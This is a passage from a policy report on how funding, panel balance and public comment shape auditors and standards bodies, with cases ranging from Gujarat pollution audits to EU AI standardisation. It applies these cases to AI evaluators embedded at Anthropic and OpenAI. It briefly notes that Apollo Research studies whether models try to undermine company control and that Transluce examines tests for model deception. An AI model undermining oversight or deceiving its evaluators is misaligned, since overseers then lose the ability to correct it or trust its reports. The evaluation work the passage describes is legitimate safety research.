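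The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
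4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their smoke. The engineers measured the smoke themselves and found that only 41% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

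Duflo and colleagues considered other explanations for the cluster, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply, or the regulator setting the limit at a level most of them could barely meet. In either case, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too, but they didn't.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution when the pool paid them than when a factory did, so the new rules changed how the same firms behaved as well as which firms got the work.

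The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. If pollution followed a bell curve, a typical factory under the new system would be dirtier than about 42% of old-system factories, instead of 50%. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

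The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could accept the higher fee and still take bribes. Even with repeat measurements, they would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned, since factories could still choose whom to hire.

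The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled funding works by itself. The researchers also raised the money for the pool, so the experiment didn't test a pool that polluters paid into. The auditors were measuring smoke against an existing limit. An engineer can check their readings by measuring the smoke again, but no one can check in the same way whether a committee chose the right limit. So the results apply more directly to the people who test AI systems than to the people who write the standards.

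### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Bond ratings show what can happen when the payer changes in the other direction. A rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in 1970 the American agency Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard and Poor's.

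In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard and Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

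Standard and Poor's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings weren't necessarily worse, because the agency might have been too harsh when investors were paying. But if it had been correcting a general harshness, it would have had no reason to raise ratings only for those bonds.

Investors also have their own interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which participants who rated companies for investors tended to favour their client's position, though less so when a company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

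The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further and argues that issuer-paid ratings are the less biased kind. It points out that even in the 2008 financial crisis, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but they could have done so while rating all of them too generously, just as a teacher who adds ten marks to every exam still ranks the students correctly.

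Replacing company money with other money can change the direction of a bias instead of removing it. A foundation that thinks AI might destroy humanity could fund drafters who agree, and an insurer might want a standard that makes it easier to refuse claims. But these funders would at least not be paying for rules about their own products.

### The alcohol trial and the Health Effects Institute

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) once had a firewall between funders and scientists that looked sound but failed. The agency planned a ten-year, $100 million trial of whether one alcoholic drink a day protects against heart disease, and five drinks companies pledged about two-thirds of the money. The companies were to pay through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that Congress created to accept private donations for the agency's work. This arrangement was meant to keep them from dealing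 directly with the scientists.

But in March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that NIH officials and researchers had already courted the industry years earlier. An internal inquiry then found that staff at the agency's alcohol institute had concealed some of these contacts from colleagues and had steered the grant towards a favoured researcher. NIH's advisers concluded that the contacts appeared to have biased the planning of the trial towards finding a benefit. They also doubted that the trial was large and long enough to detect some of alcohol's harms, such as cancer. NIH director Francis Collins stopped the trial that June.

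The firewall covered the money but not the earlier conversations. By the time the Foundation was handling donations, the researchers had already settled on a question and a design that the companies were willing to fund. The trial might still have found no benefit, and the companies would then have funded a result they didn't want. Stopping the large randomised trial also lost a chance to settle a question that decades of conflicting observational studies have not resolved.

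The Health Effects Institute in Boston has a much better reputation. It has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. For most of its history, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and truck makers have each provided about half of its core budget. Its directors have no ties to either side. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The Institute publishes the results whether or not its sponsors like them.

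Its best-known test was the Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that death rates were about 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after they adjusted for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

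Harvard agreed to give the data to the Institute, which chose an outside team led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski. The team checked the records, repeated the original calculations and analysed the data in many other ways. In 2000 it reported a difference in death rates of about 28%, almost the same as the original finding. Vehicle makers, who paid for half of the Institute's work, had little reason to welcome this result. The team also reported some complications that critics of the limits could use, such as a stronger link between pollution and death among people with less education.

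One unwelcome result doesn't prove that an organisation is free of bias, but the way the Institute is funded gives some reason to expect more such results. Its two main funders are a regulator and the industry it regulates, so a study that pleases one will often annoy the other. The Center for Indoor Air Research, by contrast, depended on the tobacco industry alone for funding.

Joint funding has its own weakness. If a government opposed to air-quality rules stopped paying the EPA's share, the Institute would have to shrink or depend more on the companies.

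### Fees that companies can't withhold

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organisation, writes American accounting standards. It used to depend on sales of its publications and on donations, many of them from accounting firms and the companies that had to follow its rules. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed on American stock markets have had to fund it through an annual fee that rises with their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the Board's budget.

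Congress passed the law after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron had earlier considered giving money to the body that writes international accounting standards, and an email from its auditor showed that it wanted to know whether a donation would get it better access.

Secure funding from the levy may have made FASB bolder in a long dispute over stock options. In the 1990s, the Board wanted companies to count the options they gave employees as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Companies and the US Senate objected, and in 1995 the Board settled for asking companies to disclose the cost in a note. In 2004, with the levy in place, it required companies to count the expense. But the accounting scandals had also weakened the opposition, and many companies had already started to do so voluntarily.

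The levy didn't protect FASB from politicians. In March 2009, members of Congress told its chairman to relax the rules on how banks valued their assets or face legislation, and FASB relaxed them about three weeks later. Companies that can't cut a standards body's budget can still lobby the people who can change its legal powers.

Sarbanes-Oxley also left the payment of auditors much as it was, and American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. Duflo and colleagues report that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

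Britain introduced a levy on gambling companies in April 2025. Before then, the companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but they could largely decide how much to give and to whom. They now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. An online casino that keeps £200 million a year owes £2.2 million, whatever the researchers find. The Gambling Commission collects the money and public bodies distribute it, with 20% for research, 30% for prevention and 50% for treatment.

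It's too early to tell whether the levy has changed what researchers find. Their budget will grow when people lose more money gambling, which could be a drawback. But this gives them a much weaker incentive than a donor who can stop paying a particular researcher, since no single study is likely to affect the total.

### Boards and pooled funds for AI

Some researchers want to bring the accounting model to AI. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent board to develop and update methods for auditing AI systems. They worry that separate groups will otherwise produce inconsistent standards that go out of date as the technology changes. The board would separate the people who write audit rules from those who carry out the audits, but someone would still have to pay for it.

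A levy could supply the money, but it requires a law, and the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI don't have one. They could come fairly close to a levy by paying several years' contributions in advance to an independent trustee, with no refund if they leave. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements on funding and model access with a similar aim.

Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy, because 42 audit firms took part there in the first year, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model. The nonprofit METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a small pool of evaluators would be an improvement if the companies couldn't reject the one they were given.

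### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace.

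Under Anthropic's policy, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial requirement because it is funded by donations. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But it can't assess companies without their cooperation, and they also give it free use of their models.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can insist on redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

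METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for a company worried about the speed of AI progress, but withholding the information conflicts with one purpose of outside evaluation. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies need detailed public evidence about one another's safety work before they can develop serious shared standards. Cotra adds that publishing the evidence makes it harder for a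 company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Some details would help competitors make their models both safer and more powerful, and the company under assessment currently decides whether to withhold them.

How much is hidden seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR pointed out in the text.

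The critic SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

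METR's record answers part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR then agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have made either criticism.

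But Gyges is right that Anthropic holds the authority. It invited METR, and no law requires it to let the team stay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

In November, OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. The rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

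Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

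In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

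The assessors' short terms may matter more than the power to redact. If OpenAI disliked an assessor's report, it could let the pilot end and invite someone else next time, without having to expel anyone. An assessor who hopes to return has some reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did when factories could choose whom to hire. This doesn't show that Apollo Research or Transluce will soften its findings. Both have the right to describe the limits of their access, which lets outsiders notice if those limits tighten.

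### Clauses for a real firewall

A firewall for an AI safety standard, and for the evaluators who test models against it, would need at least these clauses:

- Companies pay into a common fund by law, or pay several years in advance with no refund if they leave.
- The convener publishes a record of its contacts with funders, starting with the first conversation about the project and not with the first payment.
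- People with no ties to the funders decide what the standard will cover and what questions its tests must answer.
- Those same people appoint the drafters and evaluators, and no funder can reject or dismiss one. If several evaluators are qualified, a random draw decides which company each one assesses.
- Funders see a draft when the public does. If the drafters need a company to check a fact earlier, they publish the question and the answer.
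- A company may ask for redactions only on listed grounds, such as security or personal privacy, and an outside arbiter settles disputes. The published text marks every redaction and explains whether a conclusion depends on it.
- A company may delay publication only for a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the arbiter agrees that it needs longer to repair a dangerous flaw.
- Access to models and records lasts for the whole agreed term. If a company ends it early, the evaluators can announce this and publish what they have found so far.
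- A second team, which the company didn't choose, repeats a random sample of the tests without warning.
- Drafters and evaluators hold no shares in the companies, and they wait for a set period before taking a job with one.

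## Do balanced panels stop funders from dominating?

Balance rules can stop a funder from taking most of the seats on a drafting panel. They are less effective at limiting the funder's allies in the other seats, because they classify members by declared role, such as producer or user, and not by who pays them.

### The American rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards and sets the procedure they must follow. Under its *Essential Requirements*, each organisation divides its voting members into interest categories. It must consider at least producers, users and a "general interest" group, which can include academics and consumer advocates.

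No category should hold a majority of the seats, and for safety standards the cap is one-third. These limits aren't strict, because ANSI can approve a different formula, and an organisation that misses them has to look for more members but can keep working. AARST (2026), which writes American standards on radon gas, says that no category "should" exceed a third, which in standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement ("shall").

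AARST does use "shall" for a separate rule, the ban on dominance. ANSI's version bars any category, person or organisation from using superior leverage, strength or representation to deny other views a fair hearing. A company with a single vote could break this rule if it employed the chair and supplied every draft. But ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing, and outsiders may not know they have grounds to complain.

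Someone who loses a dispute over a standard can appeal to the organisation that wrote it, and then to ANSI. ANSI considers whether the organisation followed proper procedure, not whether its technical decision was right. A critic of a lenient safety test could therefore win a fairer hearing without getting the test changed.

Under the one-third cap, producers can also often block a text with just one ally, because panels commonly need two-thirds of the votes to approve it. On a panel of nine, three producers can't block a text that the other six support, but they can if one of the six joins them. Blocking is most useful to a company that would prefer no standard at all.

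### Balanced on paper

Each organisation defines its own categories, and they vary a lot. In one project listed by ANSI, on auditing management systems, the categories are company, individual, government and organisation. A self-employed consultant whose only client was an auditing firm could presumably sit as an individual. Another ANSI-listed project, on repairing medical devices, includes independent repair firms among the affected parties, but its categories are industry, regulatory, users and general interest. The repair firms would have to share a category, perhaps with the manufacturers they compete with.

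Suppose an AI safety panel has nine seats, three for each of ANSI's basic categories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fill the producer seats. The users are a bank that runs its customer service on one of their models, a software company that resells another, and a consultant who advises businesses on buying them. The general-interest members are a professor with a grant from one of the companies, a nonprofit that another company funds, and an auditor who hopes to work for all three. The panel meets the one-third cap, yet all nine members have a financial tie to the companies.

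Ties don't determine how people will vote. The bank might want a very strict test, since it will get the blame if the chatbot misleads its customers. The reseller may have much more to lose from a strict standard, but the cap treats both as the same kind of member.

Balancing a panel can still help when the added members disagree with the funder's experts. In the earlier example, the funder's five experts would allow failure rates of 5% to 9%, with a median of 7%. If three experts who would allow 1%, 2% and 3% join them, the median falls to 5.5%, and a product that fails 6% of the time no longer counts as safe. If the three newcomers instead come from consumer groups and universities but would allow 6%, 7% and 8%, the panel looks just as balanced, but the median stays at 7%.

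The history of the American ventilation standard gives some support to the idea that balanced panels can stop funders from dominating. The smoke-free draft came from a committee whose chairman had chosen members with a mix of interests.

### Two cases in the Supreme Court

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a safety code for boilers that most American states have made law. The code requires heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. By 1971, McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A smaller rival, Hydrolevel, had just won over an important customer. Its device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel.

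John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped draft a letter asking the society about cutoffs with a time delay. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. The society's staff passed it to the chairman, who therefore answered a letter he had helped draft. His reply suggested that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

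In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the society was liable under antitrust law because it had given these men the authority to speak in its name, even though it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it.

A cap on seats would not have stopped the scheme, which didn't need a vote or a change to the code. An AI standard would need interpreting too. If it required testing "before release", someone would have to decide whether a company may first give an untested model to its own staff. A convener that balanced its drafting panel but let one member answer such questions would leave a large gap in its protection against funder influence.

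The second case concerns the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the association considered a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. One of its expert panels had approved the proposal, but it also needed a majority of the members at the association's annual meeting.

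Allied Tube & Conduit was the country's largest maker of steel conduit. It and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone signed up 155, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, group leaders directed their recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as planned, only 164 other people opposed it.

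The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had followed the letter of its rules. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that Allied Tube could still face antitrust liability. The Court said companies may argue for their interests in a private standards body but may not pack it with people who share their economic interest in restraining competition.

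Antitrust law gives standards bodies a reason to guard against this, though Congress has weakened it somewhat. Since 2004, a body that notifies the government of its work can limit its liability to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount. Hydrolevel and the maker of plastic conduit sued as rivals who had lost sales. The larger problem for AI is that a lenient safety standard that suited every AI company might leave no injured competitor to sue.

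### How advisers with company ties vote

The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and for years it let many people with company ties take part. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011.

Advisers whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug supported the company more often than advisers without ties (odds ratio 1.49). If advisers without ties supported the company half the time, those with ties only to that company would support it about 60% of the time. For people who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean support about 83% of the time on the same assumption. But advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors were not clearly more likely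 to support it than advisers without ties (odds ratio 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

The influence of rival payments may partly cancel out, or an expert who works for several companies may depend less on any one of them. Selection could also explain some of the pattern, because a company would naturally invite doctors who already liked its drug onto its advisory board. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a panel, since the exclusive tie predicts the vote regardless.

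Conflicted members' votes didn't necessarily change the outcome. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006), an earlier study, recalculated drug panels' votes without those members. Most margins became less favourable to the drug, but the majority never switched sides. Members of a drafting committee have more chances to influence the result, because they also propose wording and argue about it for months before anyone votes.

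Pham-Kanter's finding might suggest choosing AI experts who work with several laboratories instead of one. That makes sense for a clause that would help OpenAI at Google's expense. It is less reassuring for a clause requiring all frontier developers to pay for outside tests, because the developers would share the same interest.

### Keeping conflicted people out of the chair

For medical guidelines, the US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) recommended that people with conflicts of interest make up only a minority of a panel and not chair it. It also recommended that funders have no role in developing the guideline.

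Barring chairs with conflicts of interest addresses a problem that a seat cap misses, since a chair can decide what the panel discusses and when discussion ends. It was also a big change from normal practice. *Failure of Clinical Practice Guidelines to Meet Institute of Medicine Standards* (Kung, Miller and Mackowiak, 2012) examined 114 guidelines, fewer than half of which gave any information about conflicts. Among those that did, 71% of the chairs had one. Many of the guidelines were older than the recommendations, so the figures are better evidence of earlier practice than of compliance.

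There is very little evidence that such rules change what panels recommend. The most suggestive case is the American College of Chest Physicians' 2012 guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. The College put methodologists without important conflicts of interest in charge of the chapters and restricted the role of conflicted experts in the final decisions. The new edition made far fewer strong recommendations than the previous one. But the panel also graded evidence more strictly than before, which alone could explain much of the change.

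A rule that limits industry-funded members to a minority of the panel can also be too weak. Only about a fifth of the people who wrote the disputed sepsis guidelines had acknowledged taking money from Eli Lilly, so that panel would easily have met the rule.

### Who sits on the EU's AI committee

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing the standards for the EU's AI Act. Its voting rules balance countries rather than interest groups. Each national member of a CEN committee sends up to three delegates, who vote, according to training material from CEN and CENELEC (2026). European consumer and trade union organisations attend as observers without a vote. But in the working groups that draft the text, they have the same rights as other experts, according to another CEN and CENELEC (2026) presentation.

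In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify the committee's members for its report *Bias baked in* and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European businesses, but most of those businesses had only one representative, whereas Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

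The count depends heavily on LinkedIn. The committee's secretariat didn't answer a request for a list of members, so the researchers searched for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or were named in other people's posts. They couldn't confirm every membership. Consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their role more than civil servants do, since it can win them clients, but the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias of this kind.

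The members the researchers missed could change the result. The European Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 people, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 came from either, to 68%, if all of them did.

The committee doesn't appear to have responded to the count, but the European Commission did. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry still made up the majority and defended this as normal for highly technical work. It added that many more civil society experts took part than in the drafting of other safety rules.

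A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group had started in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in that survey. ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation whose representative leads the group, reported a plan to compare the answers with attendance records. Outsiders can't check how many people replied because the results are on a platform they can't open.

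The two counts may not conflict, since much depends on who counts as independent. If the 24 consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory included under industry were classed as independent, only 54 of the 143 people it counted, or 38%, would represent industry. The survey may not have classified consultants this way, but the example shows how much one label can change industry's share. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, and sources told the campaign group that large companies pay some of them to join national committees in countries where the companies have no office.

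National committees decide how each country votes. Some publish their membership lists, which are firmer evidence than LinkedIn. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch committee and more than half of the 89 on the British one, which had two members from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points, but "they all have the same line manager".

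Long membership lists can also hide how few people do the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the drafting and at most five wrote anything. A cap on seats would do little to change that.

Even so, large companies haven't always got their way. According to an expert on the committee, American technology companies pushed it to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. The committee wrote EN 18286 instead, after a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year. The companies' opponents could measure the proposal against the AI Act, which probably helped them more than a few extra seats would have.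 A private body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such law behind it.

### The committee in 2026

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Civil society groups such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights took part.

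Some of these groups now have significant roles. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but the money has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

The drafting has been slow. At the end of 2025, the group drafting the risk-management standard was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and the Commission had asked for major changes to the cybersecurity draft. Separate drafts on human oversight and accuracy were due to go out for public comment in early 2026. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, while some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large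 companies were stalling. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the postponed obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay gives the smaller organisations more time to take part, but companies can more easily afford a long process.

According to CEN-CENELEC, the time-saving measures of October 2025 let a delayed draft skip its second national vote if it passes the first. Who sits in the small group that writes the draft therefore matters more.

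The public still can't see who drafts the standards. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the EU's highest court has ordered access to finished standards but hasn't ruled on participant lists or meeting minutes. The problem extends well beyond Europe. Roberts and Ziosi relied on interviews partly because many standards bodies publish so little about who proposes and drafts their texts.

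The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. But the Ombudsman also suggested ways for the Commission to press for more openness, and publicised them two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

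Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against a complete ban, but the rule for medical guidelines would let those experts stay as long as they didn't chair the group or form its majority. To apply that rule, the committee would need a reliable list of its members' employers and, for consultants, their clients, but the official membership list gives only the national body that appointed each person.

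## Does public comment correct a standard or add to industry's influence?

Public comment both corrects standards and adds to industry's influence. Drafters often fix details that commenters point out, but companies usually comment more than anyone else and have often spoken to the drafters long before the public sees a draft. Most of the evidence concerns US federal rules, because researchers can compare the proposed rule, the comments and the final text, a record that is rarely as complete for voluntary standards.

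### What drafters owe a commenter

With narrow exceptions, a US federal agency has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment, consider the comments and respond to the significant ones (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) calls the last of these duties a familiar principle of administrative law. The agency has to give commenters reasons, but it doesn't have to agree with them. A court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important objection.

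Commenting also protects a company's right to sue, since a company that doesn't raise an objection in its comments usually can't raise it in court later. Companies therefore have reason to comment at length even when they don't expect to persuade anyone. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, report that organised interests submit huge comments that seem intended for "packing the record" before a lawsuit, while individuals mostly send mass comments with little new information.

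For a voluntary standard, the duty to answer comments comes from the standards body's own procedure. Under ANSI's rules, drafters must try to resolve each objection and send the objector a written answer with reasons. Unresolved objections go to the voting members, who may change their votes. On paper, this is more than a federal agency must do for an individual commenter. But the objector can appeal only on procedure, and a court won't normally review the drafters' technical reasoning. A body that doesn't follow ANSI's procedure or a similar one has to do only what it has promised commenters. The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI don't appear to have promised a comment period.

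A private body can invite comments and still ignore most of them. The council that accredits American law schools decided to repeal its Standard 206, on diversity, although most commenters wanted to keep it. In *Do Notice and Comment Periods' Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026), the Stanford law professor Richard Thompson Ford suspects that most council members had made up their minds beforehand, but accepts that the objections may not have persuaded them. Comments shouldn't be treated as votes, because anyone with enough money can organise a large number of them, as Philip Morris did over the American ventilation standard.

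### Whose comments change American rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. Some earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules limiting toxic air pollution from different industries. On average, industry submitted 81% of the comments on a rule and public-interest groups submitted 4%. Industry commented on every rule, while public-interest groups commented on fewer than half.

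The EPA discussed an average of 22 significant issues per rule and made changes on 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Most of that tilt seems to come from who commented. Judging from the averages, commenters asked for a weaker rule on about 16 of the 22 issues and a stricter one on about six. If the EPA had accepted both kinds of request at the same rate, nearly three-quarters of the changes would still have weakened the rules.

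The EPA's different treatment of the two kinds of request may also have innocent explanations. Removing a major requirement after the comment period is legally safer than adding one, which may oblige an agency to publish a new proposal and start again. The EPA might also have made its proposals extra strict because it expected to compromise.

Wagner and her co-authors couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones. The EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for the weaker text and public-interest groups for the stricter text. Their coders also disagreed a lot about some changes, especially those that favoured public-interest groups. The finding of a large gap in participation is more reliable because it comes from a simple count.

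Federal agencies often reply to public comments without changing the rule. Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

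Love's finding is a reason not to measure a company's influence by how often an agency mentions it. It doesn't show that agencies ignore the public, since an agency should leave the text alone when a comment makes a bad argument. It also doesn't show that comments caused the changes in the remaining third, because an agency may have had other reasons for them.

Other counts suggest that comments have a real but limited effect. *When Will They Listen?* reports that on economically important rules, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change policy much less often. *DOCKET* (2026) includes a sample of 1,000 comments, each paired with a provision the agency had changed or added. An AI model judged that the agency had adopted the comment's wording in 13.8% of the pairs, addressed its concern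 in different words in another 15.8%, and rejected its suggestion in 35.4%.

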